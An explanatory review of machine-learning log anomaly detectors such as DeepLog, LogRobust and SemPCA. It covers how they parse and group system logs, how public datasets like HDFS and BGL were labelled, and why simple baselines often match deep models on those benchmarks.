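# Reliability of machine-learning log anomaly detectors in production systems: known failure modes and how they are evaluated

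## How a learned log anomaly detector works

A log anomaly detector is a program that reads the messages a computer system records about its own activity and raises an alarm when their pattern looks abnormal. A learned detector uses machine learning to infer from past logs what counts as abnormal, whereas older tools apply rules that engineers wrote by hand. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Log Data* (Landauer, Onder and colleagues, 2022) surveys 61 publications that use neural networks for this task, 57 of them from 2019 or later. Many such detectors have near-perfect scores on public test data, but an operator also needs to know whether the score would hold on other logs and whether an alarm leads to the fault behind it. Both depend on how the detector turns log messages into alarms.

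### Why operators want alarms from logs

Programmers put print statements into their code, and each time a running program reaches one, it writes a line to the log. The line contains a short message, usually a timestamp, and often a severity level such as INFO or ERROR. *Robust Log-Based Anomaly Detection on Unstable Log Data* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) cites a count of one logging line in every 58 lines of source code, across two Microsoft systems and two open-source projects. Most of the output records routine work, such as a process starting, a virtual machine restarting or a user opening a file. A few lines are traces of a failure or an intrusion, and operators want to find those before the damage spreads.

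Large production systems write too many log lines for people to read them all. Alibaba's cloud systems write about 120 to 200 million lines an hour, according to a figure quoted in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (Le and Zhang, 2022). Engineers have traditionally searched the logs for words such as "failed", "exception" and "error", but *Experience Report* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) calls this method laborious and error-prone at modern scale.

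A keyword search also misses any fault that leaves no telltale word. Landauer and colleagues give the example of a daily backup that starts at an unscheduled hour, so that every line is ordinary and only the time is wrong. They call this a contextual anomaly, and they use "collective anomaly" for a group of events that look harmless one by one but suspicious together. Some faults show up only as a missing message, which a keyword search cannot find. *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes one in HDFS (the Hadoop Distributed File System, which stores large files as blocks across many machines), where the central server fails to update its records after a block is deleted.

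### Parsing: from messages to templates

Most learned detectors follow four steps that Le and Zhang describe. They parse the messages, group them, turn each group into numbers, and pass the numbers to a model.

The parser tries to recover the print statement that produced each message. Given "Took 10 seconds to build instance." it should return `Took * seconds to build instance.`, where the asterisk stands for the value that changes from run to run. The constant part is the log template, which papers also call a log event or log key. In the HDFS logs that Du and colleagues used, parsing reduces 11 million lines to 29 templates.

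Drain is a common choice of parser. Le and Zhang use it, as do Zhang and colleagues. Drain handles messages one at a time and doesn't need access to the source code. It sorts each message by its number of words and then by its opening words, which leaves a short list of templates that could fit. It then compares the message with each template word by word. If enough words match, the message joins the closest template, and Drain replaces each word that differs with an asterisk. If too few match, the message becomes a new template. For example, "Took 10 seconds to build instance." and "Took 12 seconds to build instance." share five of six words, so the number becomes an asterisk.

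The method mistakes a variable for a constant when its value happens not to vary. Zhang and colleagues show a case from a Microsoft service where Drain kept the parameter value "rtc" as part of the message's fixed text. The resulting template doesn't match the logging statement in the code, but every later step treats it as correct.

Deleting a virtual machine in OpenStack, software for running clouds of virtual machines, is a small example from Du and colleagues' paper that can be followed through the whole pipeline. The templates and their numbers below come from the paper, but the machine's name and the error values are made up.

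| Raw message | Template | Number |
|---|---|---|
| instance: vm-7c1e Terminating instance | `instance: * Terminating instance` | 37 |
| instance: vm-7c1e Instance destroyed successfully | `instance: * Instance destroyed successfully` | 38 |
| instance: vm-7c1e Error from libvirt during unfilter. Code=9 Error=timeout | `instance: * Error from libvirt during unfilter. Code=* Error=*` | 67 |

In a normal deletion the third message would have been template 39, `instance: * Deleting instance files *`. (Libvirt is the library that OpenStack uses here to control virtual machines.)

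### Grouping: windows and sessions

Hundreds of machines may be starting and stopping at once, so their messages are interleaved in the log. If the messages carry an identifier, the detector can group them by it into sessions. All three messages above name the same virtual machine, so they belong to one session, along with any other messages about that machine. HDFS messages name a storage block, and each block's messages form a session.

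Logs without such an identifier are usually divided into windows. Fixed windows group messages by count or time, for example every 100 messages or every hour. A sliding window moves forward by less than its own length, so neighbouring windows overlap and the same message can appear in several of them.

This choice determines how much an operator has to read after an alarm. In the data that Le and Zhang prepared, an HDFS session averages 19 messages, while an hour of logs from Thunderbird, a supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories, averages nearly 48,000. A detector that flags the right hour on Thunderbird is scored as correct in a test, but an operator would still have about 48,000 messages to search. Shorter windows narrow the search, but Le and Zhang point out that they can split an anomaly into pieces that each look normal.

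### Representation: order, counts and meaning

Neural networks take numbers as input, and detectors differ in what they turn into numbers. The simplest option is to list the template numbers in order, so the failed deletion becomes the sequence 37, 38, 67.

A count vector records how often each template occurs and ignores order. Over templates 37, 38, 39 and 67, the failed deletion gives (1, 1, 0, 1), while a healthy one at the same point gives (1, 1, 1, 0). Before neural networks came into use, detectors mostly worked on count vectors alone. Invariant mining, for example, looks for relations between counts that hold in normal runs, such as equal numbers of files opened and closed, and flags sessions that break them. Principal component analysis measures how far a session's vector lies from the region where most vectors fall.

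Both options throw away the words. To a detector that works on template numbers, 39 and 67 are two arbitrary labels, and nothing marks one of them as an error. The third option keeps the meaning. LogRobust, the detector that Zhang and colleagues built, strips punctuation and filler words from a template, splits run-together names such as "TypeDeclaration", and looks up each remaining word in a public dictionary of word vectors, where words of similar meaning have similar lists of 300 numbers. The template's own vector is then

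V = (1/N) · Σ wᵢvᵢ

where N is the number of words, vᵢ the vector of word i and wᵢ its weight. The weight is the word's share of the template multiplied by the logarithm of (all templates ÷ templates that contain the word). A word that occurs in every template therefore gets a weight of zero, since it cannot tell one template from another. The benefit comes when a programmer rewords a message: its template number changes completely, but its vector should move only a little.

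### Forecasting detectors

DeepLog, from 2017, was the first log anomaly detector to use an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. It trains only on normal logs, using short histories of log templates and the template that followed each one. For example, from the normal sequence of template IDs 22, 5, 11, 9, 11, 26, it pairs the history (22, 5, 11) with 9 and the history (5, 11, 9) with 11. After training, it uses the latest few templates to assign each known template a probability of coming next.

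Several different messages can be normal at the same point in a log. For example, a program that tries to reach another machine may next log that it is waiting or that it has connected. DeepLog therefore ranks the templates by probability and accepts any of the top g. In the OpenStack case, Du and colleagues use a history of three templates (26, 37, 38, where 26 is an earlier message of the same task) and set g to 1. The top prediction is 39, but the log shows 67, so DeepLog raises an alarm. Because DeepLog checks each message, it can show that the sequence became abnormal after the machine was destroyed and before its files were deleted. That helps an operator a good deal, but it doesn't explain why libvirt failed.

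On HDFS, Du and colleagues used a history of ten messages and set g to 9, which seems high for only 29 templates. A lower g would cause many false alarms, because one unexpected message is enough to flag a whole session. With g at 5, about 99.8% of normal messages fell within the accepted set, but a normal session of 19 messages would still have about a 3.7% chance of at least one miss, if misses are independent. Across the half a million normal sessions in the test, this would mean around 20,000 false alarms, more than the number of real anomalies. Raising g reduces false alarms but lets more anomalies go undetected.

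A second part of DeepLog tracks the values the parser strips out, including the time between messages. For each template, a separate network predicts the next values, and a prediction error far outside the usual range raises an alarm. When Du and colleagues slowed the creation of two virtual machines by throttling the network, this part detected both. If an operator reports a false alarm, DeepLog adjusts its weights to accept the new sequence.

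LogAnomaly (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2019) keeps the forecasting design and the training on normal logs, but its LSTM uses template counts as well as template order. It also represents word meaning through template2vec, which uses lists of synonyms and antonyms to place words such as "up" and "down" far apart. When an unknown template appears between retrainings, LogAnomaly matches it to the most similar known one, which is meant to avoid a false alarm for every reworded message. Neither DeepLog nor LogAnomaly has an attention layer in the versions that Le and Zhang tested.

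Le and Zhang call these forecasting detectors semi-supervised because they train on logs known to be normal, while Chen and colleagues call them unsupervised. The detectors are attractive because normal logs are plentiful and because they can catch kinds of faults nobody has seen before. However, they detect departures from the training logs rather than faults themselves, and a harmless software update also causes such departures.

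### Classifiers, and what attention does

A classifier labels a whole window or session as normal or anomalous. The standard example is LogRobust, a supervised detector. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 6,000 normal and 6,000 anomalous HDFS sessions, but few operators have that many labelled anomalies. The model uses two LSTMs, one reading the session forwards and the other backwards (a Bi-LSTM), with an attention layer on top.

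After processing a session, the network has one list of numbers for each message, which summarises that message and its surroundings. An attention layer combines these lists into the single list used to classify the whole session. It computes a weight for each message, multiplies the message's list by that weight, and adds up the results, so that messages with large weights dominate the sum. In LogRobust's notation, the weight at position t is αₜ = tanh(Wₜ · hₜ), where hₜ is the message's list and Wₜ holds values that the network learns in training. The last layer turns the sum Σ αₜhₜ into a probability for each class.

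These weights are the attention scores. They are not guaranteed to be highest for the messages most relevant to an anomaly, such as the libvirt error in the OpenStack session, because the network is trained only on whether each session as a whole is anomalous, not on which messages matter. Each hₜ also contains information from neighbouring messages, so a high score at one position may partly reflect the message beside it.

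*Semi-supervised Log-based Anomaly Detection via Probabilistic Label Estimation* (2021) describes PLELog, a detector designed to achieve a classifier's accuracy without the labelling work. PLELog estimates how likely each unlabelled session is to be anomalous and trains on those estimates. Its classifier is a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) with attention.

SwissLog is a supervised detector that pairs a dictionary-based parser with an attention-based Bi-LSTM. According to *SwissLog*, it targets faults that change the time between messages as well as faults that change their order, because performance problems often leave the order intact.

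NeuralLog skips the parser and works from the words of the raw messages, so it avoids parsing errors. It uses a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, which relates items to one another mainly through attention. Ali, Boufaied and colleagues (2023) classify NeuralLog as supervised in *A Comprehensive Study of Machine Learning Techniques for Log-Based Anomaly Detection*.

The convolutional neural network (CNN) model learns a row of numbers for each template and stacks the rows of a session into a grid. Instead of using attention, it slides small filters over the grid to pick up patterns among nearby messages. It trains on labelled sessions, padded or cut to the same length.

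A less common design, the autoencoder, learns to reproduce normal sequences. Chen and colleagues include one in their comparison and treat poor reproduction of a sequence as the sign of an anomaly.

### How researchers score the alarms

Every test of these detectors comes down to comparing alarms with labels. Du and colleagues published enough figures on DeepLog's HDFS test to fill in the full table of counts, in sessions:

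| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled anomalous | 14,581 | 619 | 15,200 |
| Labelled normal | 833 | 552,533 | 553,366 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 14,581 out of 15,414, or 0.946. Recall is the share of anomalies the detector caught, 14,581 out of 15,200, or 0.959. Specificity is the share of normal sessions it did not flag, 552,533 out of 553,366, or 0.998. Even at that specificity, the detector raises 833 false alarms, because there are about 36 normal sessions for every anomalous one.

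F1 combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays low if either of the two is low. Here it comes to 0.953. (Du and colleagues print 96%.)

All four figures depend on the threshold at which the detector raises an alarm. Average precision (AP) measures performance without choosing a threshold. The detector ranks all sessions from most to least suspicious, and for each true anomaly, one computes the precision of the list down to and including that anomaly. AP is the mean of these values. If a list of five sessions has its two anomalies in first and fourth place, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, so AP is 0.75. AP cannot be calculated from the table above because the table gives results for only one threshold.

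These detectors first drew attention for their very high F1 scores, which Le and Zhang collect from the original papers. On HDFS, DeepLog scored 0.96, LogAnomaly 0.95, PLELog 0.96, the CNN model 0.98 and LogRobust 0.99. On BGL, a set of logs from a Blue Gene/L supercomputer, LogAnomaly scored 0.96 and PLELog 0.98.

An early result suggested that such numbers might owe as much to the data as to the networks. Du and colleagues also tested a plain frequency table that predicts the next template from the one just before it. By their error counts, it reached an F1 of 0.93 on HDFS, 0.02 below the LSTM. In 2022, Le and Zhang retested five of the detectors, varying the training data, the windows and the share of anomalies. None worked well under all conditions, and they concluded that the problem "has not been solved yet".

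## What the labels in the public log datasets mean

A detector that scores 0.99 on HDFS or BGL raises alarms almost exactly where the dataset has anomaly labels. How useful this is to an operator depends on what the labels mark. In these datasets, people labeled messages that deserve attention or sessions that ran abnormally, but not the causes of failures.

### Five things called an anomaly

Papers often conflate unusual messages, alert tags, faults, failures and root causes, which operators have to distinguish. An unusual message is one that rarely occurs, or rarely occurs at that point in the log, so a program can find it by counting, without interpreting it. An alert tag is a person's judgement about a line. *Alert Detection in System Logs* (Oliner, Aiken and Stearley, 2008) applies the tag to messages that "merit the attention of a system administrator", either because someone has to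 act at once or because the message points to an underlying problem. A fault is the defect itself, such as a worn disk or a bug in the code. A failure is the resulting breakdown, which can be anything from a major file-system malfunction to a brief loss of connection that kills a job. The root cause is the fault that set off a particular failure, so a worn disk that nobody has tried to read is a fault but not yet a root cause.

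The number of tagged lines can be very different from the number of faults. In logs from the supercomputers at Sandia National Laboratories, a disk message with the standard code for damaged or unreadable storage occurs 3,948,364 times. All of those lines fall within 66 "nodehours", Oliner and colleagues' term for everything one node (a single computer in the cluster) writes in one clock hour. That is about 60,000 tagged lines per nodehour, or 17 a second. The tags don't show how many disks were faulty, but the number was surely closer to 66 than to four million. On another machine, a message advising the replacement of a card after "excessive soft failures" occurs 41 times, in 41 different nodehours. Counting lines would make the disk problem look almost 100,000 times as large as the card problem.

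A rare message can be harmless. HDFS normally keeps three copies of each block, but it makes ten copies of some files that hold job settings, because every machine needs them. These blocks are so uncommon that an early detector flagged several hundred of them, and Hadoop experts had to explain that they were normal. A "fatal" message can also be harmless. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *LogAider a tool for diagnosing system failures*, administrators may generate such messages themselves to complete maintenance checks.

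A fault may also leave no message, as with the HDFS deletion bug. In *Detecting Large-Scale System Problems by Mining Console Logs*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2010) describe another case, in which a write to a file fails silently and the only sign is that the expected "closing file" message is missing. An administrator who tags lines one at a time cannot mark such a fault because there is no line to tag.

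### The supercomputer logs and their tags

*What Supercomputers Say* (Oliner and Stearley, 2007) was the first study of raw system logs from several supercomputers. Four of the five logs it covered became the public datasets BGL, Thunderbird, Spirit and Liberty.

| Dataset | Site | Processors | Log lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGL (Blue Gene/L) | Lawrence Livermore | 131,072 | 4,747,963 |
| Thunderbird | Sandia | 9,024 | 211,212,192 |
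| Spirit | Sandia | 1,028 | over 272 million |
| Liberty | Sandia | 512 | about 260 million |

*Loghub* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2020), which describes a public collection of 19 log datasets downloaded about 90,000 times, gives the line counts for BGL and Thunderbird. *A Taxonomy of Anomalies in Log Data* (Wittkopp, Wiesner and colleagues, 2021) gives the count for Spirit. Liberty's count is calculated by subtracting the other three from the nearly 750 million lines that Oliner and colleagues count across the four machines. The logs date from 2004 to 2006, so they record hardware and software that are now about twenty years old.

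Every line in these files starts with a label. A hyphen means the line is not an alert, and anything else is the name of an alert category. Oliner and Stearley produced the labels using expert rules and manual labelling. They could not just use the system's own severity levels, because they had found them to be an unreliable sign of an alert.

The rules are regular expressions, text patterns that a program matches against one line at a time. This method gives each alert an exact time and source, and makes it feasible to label hundreds of millions of lines. But it doesn't take the surrounding lines into account. A single network timeout may be routine while several hundred in a minute are a problem, even though the wording is the same. Similarly, a message that a node has stopped responding may indicate a fault in normal service but be expected during planned repairs.

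Oliner and colleagues found dozens of further kinds of alert that did not fit easily into the tagging scheme, including messages whose meaning depends on how fast they arrive, on nearby messages or on the state of the node. They left the rate-dependent and context-dependent messages untagged because their tools could not handle them and they did not know where to set the rate thresholds. They did tag messages that had no known or chosen remedy, because administrators said these still deserved attention.

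The 2007 paper proposes the term "operational context" for crucial information that most logs lack. Someone who has only the log cannot easily recover this information afterwards. Stearley, Ballance and Bauman argue in *A State-Machine Approach to Disambiguating Supercomputer Event Logs* that administrators who work with a machine every day usually know enough to interpret an event, but outside researchers with historical logs may draw wrong conclusions. The meaning of an event on one component often depends on what happened earlier there or elsewhere.

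### Ten categories that the first tags missed

The 2008 paper began as a test of a detector, Nodeinfo, against the original tags. Nodeinfo did little better than ranking nodehours by the amount of text in them. Oliner and colleagues then read the nodehours that Nodeinfo ranked as most suspicious but that contained no tagged lines, and found that some of these apparent false alarms were real problems.

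After checking with the administrators, the researchers added ten alert categories, which cover 7,552,458 lines in 6,325 nodehours. The administrators had studied the logs closely for years but had not known about some of these problems, and they added the new categories to their machines' monitoring. The researchers also found 80 lines that should not have been tagged. Two, on Spirit, came from an administrator's test scripts, and the other 78, on Thunderbird, seem to have come from a bug in the tagging script.

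The labeling therefore missed millions of lines but wrongly tagged only 80. Before the correction, a detector that found the new categories would have lost precision because its correct detections would have counted as false positives. The same can still happen with the messages that Oliner and colleagues deliberately left out.

Whether later papers use the corrected tags is harder to establish, because they generally cite the 2007 study for the data. For Spirit the answer is yes, at least in part. Wittkopp and colleagues took the first 5 million lines, of which 764,891 have tags, and found that two messages make up 99.4% of them, at 380,271 lines each:

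```
kernel: hda: drive not ready for command
kernel: hda: status error: status=<:HEX:> { }
```

Both are among the ten categories added in 2008. They have equal counts here, and in the 2008 totals they differ by one line and cover the same number of nodehours, so they are probably two lines written about the same event. Without these two categories, 4,349 of the first 5 million lines of Spirit would be tagged, or 0.09% instead of 15.3%. Testing a detector on this part of Spirit therefore mostly measures whether it finds one kind of disk trouble that the original labellers overlooked.

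The evidence for BGL is less clear. The 2008 revision added 284 lines to BGL. Le and Zhang count 348,460 tagged lines, as do Wittkopp and colleagues, while the copy at the original download site has 348,698. The difference of 238 is close to 284 but does not match it, so the totals alone cannot establish which corrections each copy includes. The published counts for Thunderbird and Liberty are also inconclusive.

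### What an HDFS label marks

For the HDFS dataset, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, ran sample jobs on 203 rented Amazon machines for two days and collected more than 24 million log lines, about half of which name a storage block. The team labelled each block's session as a whole, not individual lines.

Labelling half a million sessions by hand was possible because most blocks go through the same few steps. The sessions had only 680 distinct count vectors, so the team could judge each vector once, by reading the HDFS source code and asking Hadoop experts, and apply the verdict to every block that shared it. Zhu and colleagues describe this as manual labelling through handcrafted rules. A count vector ignores order and timing, so a block that logged the usual number of each message would be labelled normal even if the messages came in the wrong order or an operation took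 far too long.

Current copies of the HDFS dataset have 575,061 blocks, 16,838 (2.93%) of them labeled anomalous. The largest group of anomalies, 4,297 in the team's table, comes from the deletion bug. Labeling whole sessions can capture this bug, which labels on individual lines would miss. Another 6,175 anomalies are writes that failed at the start or that the client gave up on.

An HDFS label marks a block that took an abnormal path through the program, which does not mean that the system failed. The team saw no catastrophic failure during the two days, and most of the labelled problems affected only performance. The dataset also gives a type for each anomaly, which is closer to a diagnosis than anything in the supercomputer tags. But a type such as "write failed at beginning" describes what happened to the block, not why.

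### One name, different data

Thunderbird is so large that researchers usually test on part of it, and they do not all choose the same part. Le and Zhang use 10 million consecutive lines, of which 4,934 have alert tags (0.049%, not the 0.49% they print). Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Events to Augment Log-based Anomaly Detection Models*, use the first 10 million lines and report 353,794 tagged lines (about 3.5%), 72 times as many as Le and Zhang.

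Both counts could be correct. Wittkopp and colleagues found 226,287 tagged lines in the first 5 million, which fits the larger figure. Le and Zhang must have taken their lines from later in the log or used different tags. Either way, F1 scores from the two papers are not directly comparable, because the detectors were not tested on the same labeled data.

Like Wittkopp and colleagues, Le and Zhang use the first 5 million lines of Spirit, but they count 764,500 tagged lines rather than 764,891. The difference is tiny, but it shows that either the files or the counting methods differed. These lines are also a small and unrepresentative sample of Spirit. About 15% of them are tagged, compared with about 63% of the whole log (more than 172 million of 272 million lines, according to the two papers' totals).

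Copies of the same dataset also differ. Some lines in Loghub's copy of BGL have different labels from those in the original, and Loghub's copy of HDFS appears to lack some of the original lines. The HDFS team counted 78 more blocks and 78 more anomalies than current copies contain, so 78 anomalous blocks appear to have been lost.

A third copy of HDFS, distributed with a popular reimplementation of DeepLog, lacks the original timestamps and block identifiers. This may explain why Le and Zhang leave HDFS out of their chronological tests on the grounds that it "does not contain timestamp information". The raw HDFS messages do have timestamps, which span 38.7 hours according to Zhu and colleagues. Anyone using the stripped copy cannot train on the earlier part of the log and test on the later part.

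Researchers still cut datasets down. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026), for example, uses only a small percentage of its large line-labelled data, to keep the running time manageable and the size comparable to BGL. This is reasonable, but to compare scores, readers need to know which lines the researchers used, which copy they came from and how many had tags.

### From tagged lines to anomalous windows

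Most detectors classify windows or sessions, but the supercomputer tags apply to single lines. Le and Zhang follow the usual rule, which labels a whole window anomalous if it contains at least one tagged line. A window with one tagged message and 99 routine ones therefore gets the same label as a window of 100 tagged messages.

The rule makes anomalies more common as windows grow. These are the shares in Le and Zhang's data, calculated from their counts with the logs in time order:

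| Dataset | Tagged lines | Anomalous 100-line windows | Anomalous one-hour windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 7.3% | 10.2% | 18.5% |
| Spirit, first 5 million lines | 15.3% | 39.5% | 81.2% |
| Thunderbird, 10 million lines | 0.05% | 0.8% | 23.0% |

On Thunderbird, one line in 2,000 has a tag, but almost one hour in four counts as anomalous. On Spirit, about four hours in five count as anomalous, so a program that raised an alarm every hour would usually be right. The per-line and per-hour shares describe the same machines and differ only in how the log lines are grouped. When Le and Zhang group BGL by node instead of by time, the anomalous share rises to 45%.

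The rule also gives detectors credit for flagging an anomalous window for the wrong reason. The 4,934 tagged lines in the Thunderbird subset fall into 48 one-hour windows, or about 103 per window, a tiny share of what the machine writes in an hour. A detector that flags one of these windows because of an untagged line, such as one from a harmless software update, gets the same score as if it had found a failing disk.

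Smaller windows do not solve this problem for HDFS, because its labels apply only to whole sessions. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* points out that scoring a detector line by line would count the normal messages in an anomalous session as anomalies. The standard labels therefore cannot show whether a detector responded to the right message within a block's history.

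### What a high score shows about causes

A high score on the supercomputer logs is evidence that a detector can find stretches of log containing messages that experts considered worth an administrator's attention. On HDFS, it is evidence that the detector can recognise blocks that took an abnormal path. Either ability would help an operator with millions of lines to check, if the detector can do the same on the operator's own logs.

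A detector can find tagged messages without finding the cause of a failure. One of the categories added in 2008 consists of 437,776 lines from the software that starts jobs on the Sandia machines, with messages containing "Unknown error 15009". The error means that a job did not start, but the tag would be the same whether the cause was a bad network link, a full disk or a wrong setting. Suppose a network link breaks at 2:00 and jobs begin to fail at 2:10. If only the job errors are tagged, an alarm at 2:10 counts as a hit. An alarm at 2:00, based on the messages about the link, counts as a false alarm if the two times fall in different windows. Similarly, scoring a detector's explanations against the tags tests whether they point to tagged messages, which may all be symptoms.

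USENIX distributes the supercomputer logs, and its download page, *The LANL data*, describes them as better suited to research on detecting and predicting alerts than to modelling failures. The same page lists failure records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which from 1996 required its administrators to write up every failure they dealt with. Each record gives the start and end of the failure, the node affected and the root cause, classed as human error, environment, network, software or hardware. Researchers could test whether an alarm points to a root cause by linking records like these to the log messages from the same hours, but BGL, Thunderbird, Spirit and Liberty come with no such records.

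Researchers who want to study causes therefore tend to need other data. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) uses three public datasets to evaluate anomaly detection, but a private dataset from industry for root cause analysis.

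## How hard the public datasets are

Labellers judged HDFS by its message count vectors and the supercomputer logs by matching text patterns against single lines. A detector that only counts messages, or only checks which messages occur, therefore has most of the information that the labellers used. Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2024, *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets*) examined six public datasets, including HDFS, BGL, Thunderbird, OpenStack and Hadoop. They found that most of the anomalies are not changes in the order of messages, which is what an LSTM such as DeepLog's is meant to learn. They concluded that high detection rates on these datasets do not require advanced techniques.

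### One rule that nearly solves BGL

The clearest case is in the code repository for the review, *anomaly detection log datasets*. A script takes a random 1% of BGL's untagged lines (43,992 of them), lists their templates, and raises an alarm on any other line whose template is not on the list. It ignores order, counts and timing, and has no threshold to set. These are the results, in lines:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
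|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 348,532 | 166 | 348,698 |
| Untagged | 4,912 | 4,350,361 | 4,355,273 |

Precision is 0.986, recall is 0.9995 and F1 is 0.993, and the run takes less than a second. The F1 is higher than the published BGL scores of LogAnomaly and PLELog, but those scores are for groups of lines, so the comparison is only approximate.

The false alarms are normal messages so rare that the sample missed them. A template that occurs 500 times among the untagged lines has a 99% chance of appearing in a 1% sample, but one that occurs ten times has only about a 10% chance.

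The rule works because the experts tagged lines by their wording, so tagged lines rarely share a template with normal lines. Only 166 tagged lines shared one with the sampled normal lines. By eliminating the normal templates, the rule in effect recovers the experts' list of patterns.

An operator would have a harder time using the rule. The sample contains no tagged lines, so somebody has to know which part of the log is clean, even though the rule appears to need no labels. The sample is also random, so it includes messages from the last weeks of the log, which an operator setting up a detector in the first week would not have. Any new message from a software update would set off an alarm every time it appeared.

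### Counting messages on HDFS

The same rule does badly on HDFS, where most anomalous sessions consist of familiar messages. The repository's scripts try several other simple detectors there, each trained on about 5,600 normal sessions, or 1% of the total:

| What the detector checks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates not seen in training | 0.985 | 0.360 | 0.527 |
| Length of the session | 0.991 | 0.370 | 0.539 |
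| Count vector | 0.924 | 0.990 | 0.956 |
| Pairs of consecutive templates | 0.912 | 0.804 | 0.854 |
| Runs of three templates | 0.828 | 0.933 | 0.877 |
| Edit distance to known sequences | 0.947 | 0.576 | 0.716 |

The count-vector detector compares a session's vector with those of the training sessions and raises an alarm if none is close enough. Its F1 of 0.956 is about the same as the 0.953 calculated from DeepLog's published counts, and it takes about three seconds. However, the threshold differs between detectors (0.06 for count vectors, 0.19 for edit distance), which suggests that someone tuned it to the data, something an operator without labels could not do.

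The detectors that use message order all do worse than the one that ignores it. The detector that checks runs of ten templates flags every session in the test, for an F1 of 0.057. This is probably because much of the variation in order on HDFS is harmless, so a detector that is strict about order raises false alarms. For example, the three most common normal sessions contain the same 22 messages and differ only in where one message falls among three copies of another, presumably because several machines are handling copies of the block at once.

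Anomalous sessions can often be identified by their message counts. Of the 16,838 anomalous sessions, 2,950 contain just two messages, and another 3,182 have the most common normal count vector plus one extra message.

The repository's figures also limit how much message order could improve detection on HDFS. By its parsing, HDFS has 666 distinct count vectors, and only nine of them occur in both normal and anomalous sessions. Those nine cover 230 normal and 316 anomalous sessions. A detector that labeled every other vector correctly and called all nine anomalous would make 230 mistakes in 575,061 sessions, for an F1 of 0.993. Adding the order and timing of messages could therefore improve F1 by less than 0.01. Given how the labels were made, even the nine exceptions may only reflect differences in parsing.

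### How much the data repeat

*Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (Xiao, Sung and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the same pattern recurs. It uses a version of HDFS with 29 templates rather than the repository's 33, which gives 589 distinct count vectors for the 575,061 sessions. A few patterns dominate both versions. In the repository's figures, a single vector accounts for 300,011 sessions, more than half of the total.

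Most tests shuffle the sessions before splitting them into training and test sets. When Xiao and colleagues did this with a 70/30 split, 99.95% of the test sessions had a count vector that also occurred in training. Fewer than 100 of the about 172,500 test sessions had a new vector. A lookup table of training vectors and their labels could therefore label almost every test session correctly. Even when order is considered, 98.09% of all sessions have the same template sequence as at least one other session.

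BGL is more varied but still repetitive. Its 47,479 windows of 100 lines contain 6,280 distinct count vectors, and 88.39% of test windows in a random split match a training window.

Nearly any classifier does well under these conditions. Xiao and colleagues compared an LSTM with three classifiers that see only counts. Logistic regression adds up the counts with learned weights. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, and XGBoost builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. These are the F1 scores on randomly split data:

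| | HDFS | BGL |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.989 | 0.976 |
| Random forest | 0.998 | 0.984 |
| XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.989 |
| LSTM | 0.993 | 0.916 |

The comparison is unfair to the LSTM, which was small, trained for at most five passes through the data and had fixed settings, but it shows how easy the test is. Xiao and colleagues say that the test "largely measures interpolation over recurrence". When they kept sessions with the same count vector on the same side of the split, average precision fell for every model.

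### Simple and deep detectors side by side

A simple detector can match a neural network on one dataset by luck, so studies that compare the two on several datasets provide stronger evidence. Wu, Li and Khomh (2024) report in *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?* that a study by Yu, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that simple models can beat deep ones in speed and accuracy. Yu and colleagues attributed deep learning's apparent lead to weak baselines and poor tuning.

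Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Try with Simpler*, took principal component analysis (PCA), which normally works on count vectors, and changed only its input. Their version, SemPCA, represents each template by its meaning, much as LogRobust does, and adds up the template vectors to get one vector v for the session. PCA then finds the k directions in which the training sessions vary most. If P is the matrix with those directions as its columns, the part of v that they fail to account for is

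r = (I − PPᵀ)v

and SemPCA raises an alarm when the squared length of r exceeds a threshold. There are no layers to train and no record of order.

Yang and colleagues compared seven detectors on HDFS, BGL, part of Spirit, and private logs from a university network centre and a car maker. They trained on the earliest 60% of each dataset, used the next 10% to choose settings and tested on the last 30%. These are the F1 scores for four of the detectors. Some of the figures for BGL and Spirit are calculated from other published numbers.

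| | Plain PCA | SemPCA | DeepLog | LogRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS | 0.897 | 0.981 | 0.909 | 0.998 |
| BGL | 0.722 | 0.946 | below 0.28 | 0.999 |
| Spirit | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.939 | 0.940 |
| Car maker | 0.954 | 0.965 | 0.972 | 0.985 |
| Network centre | 0.887 | 0.953 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

SemPCA averages 0.959 and LogRobust 0.983, which Yang and colleagues call comparable. SemPCA trains at least 5,808 times faster. It also performed far better with little training data, averaging 0.908 with 1% of the BGL training sessions, while LogRobust fell to 0.718.

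The gap between SemPCA and LogRobust is larger than it looks. At the network centre, SemPCA missed 8.8% of the anomalies and LogRobust missed 0.6%, a difference an operator would notice. Yang and colleagues also used labelled sessions to choose SemPCA's threshold, so it depends on labels more than its description as unsupervised suggests.

On BGL, DeepLog's precision was 0.162. Flagging every session would have given 0.178, because 17.75% of the test sessions were anomalous. Yang and colleagues attribute the low precision to new templates, which DeepLog can never predict and so always flags as anomalies.

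The two private datasets are limited evidence that simple detectors also work on real industrial logs. In both, preset monitoring rules flagged possible anomalies, and operators then removed the false ones. A fault that the rules missed would count as normal, so these datasets mostly test whether a detector can find what the rules had already found.

Ali and colleagues ran a broader comparison, covering seven datasets and both supervised and semi-supervised detectors. Their simple supervised models were a random forest and a support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary between the two classes. Their deep supervised models were an LSTM, LogRobust and NeuralLog. On most of the datasets, the simple and deep models had about the same accuracy and prediction speed, and the simple models were less sensitive to their settings. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain why the deep models did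 no better, since Ali and colleagues tried 36 combinations of settings for each of them, compared with 10 for the random forest and 16 for the SVM.

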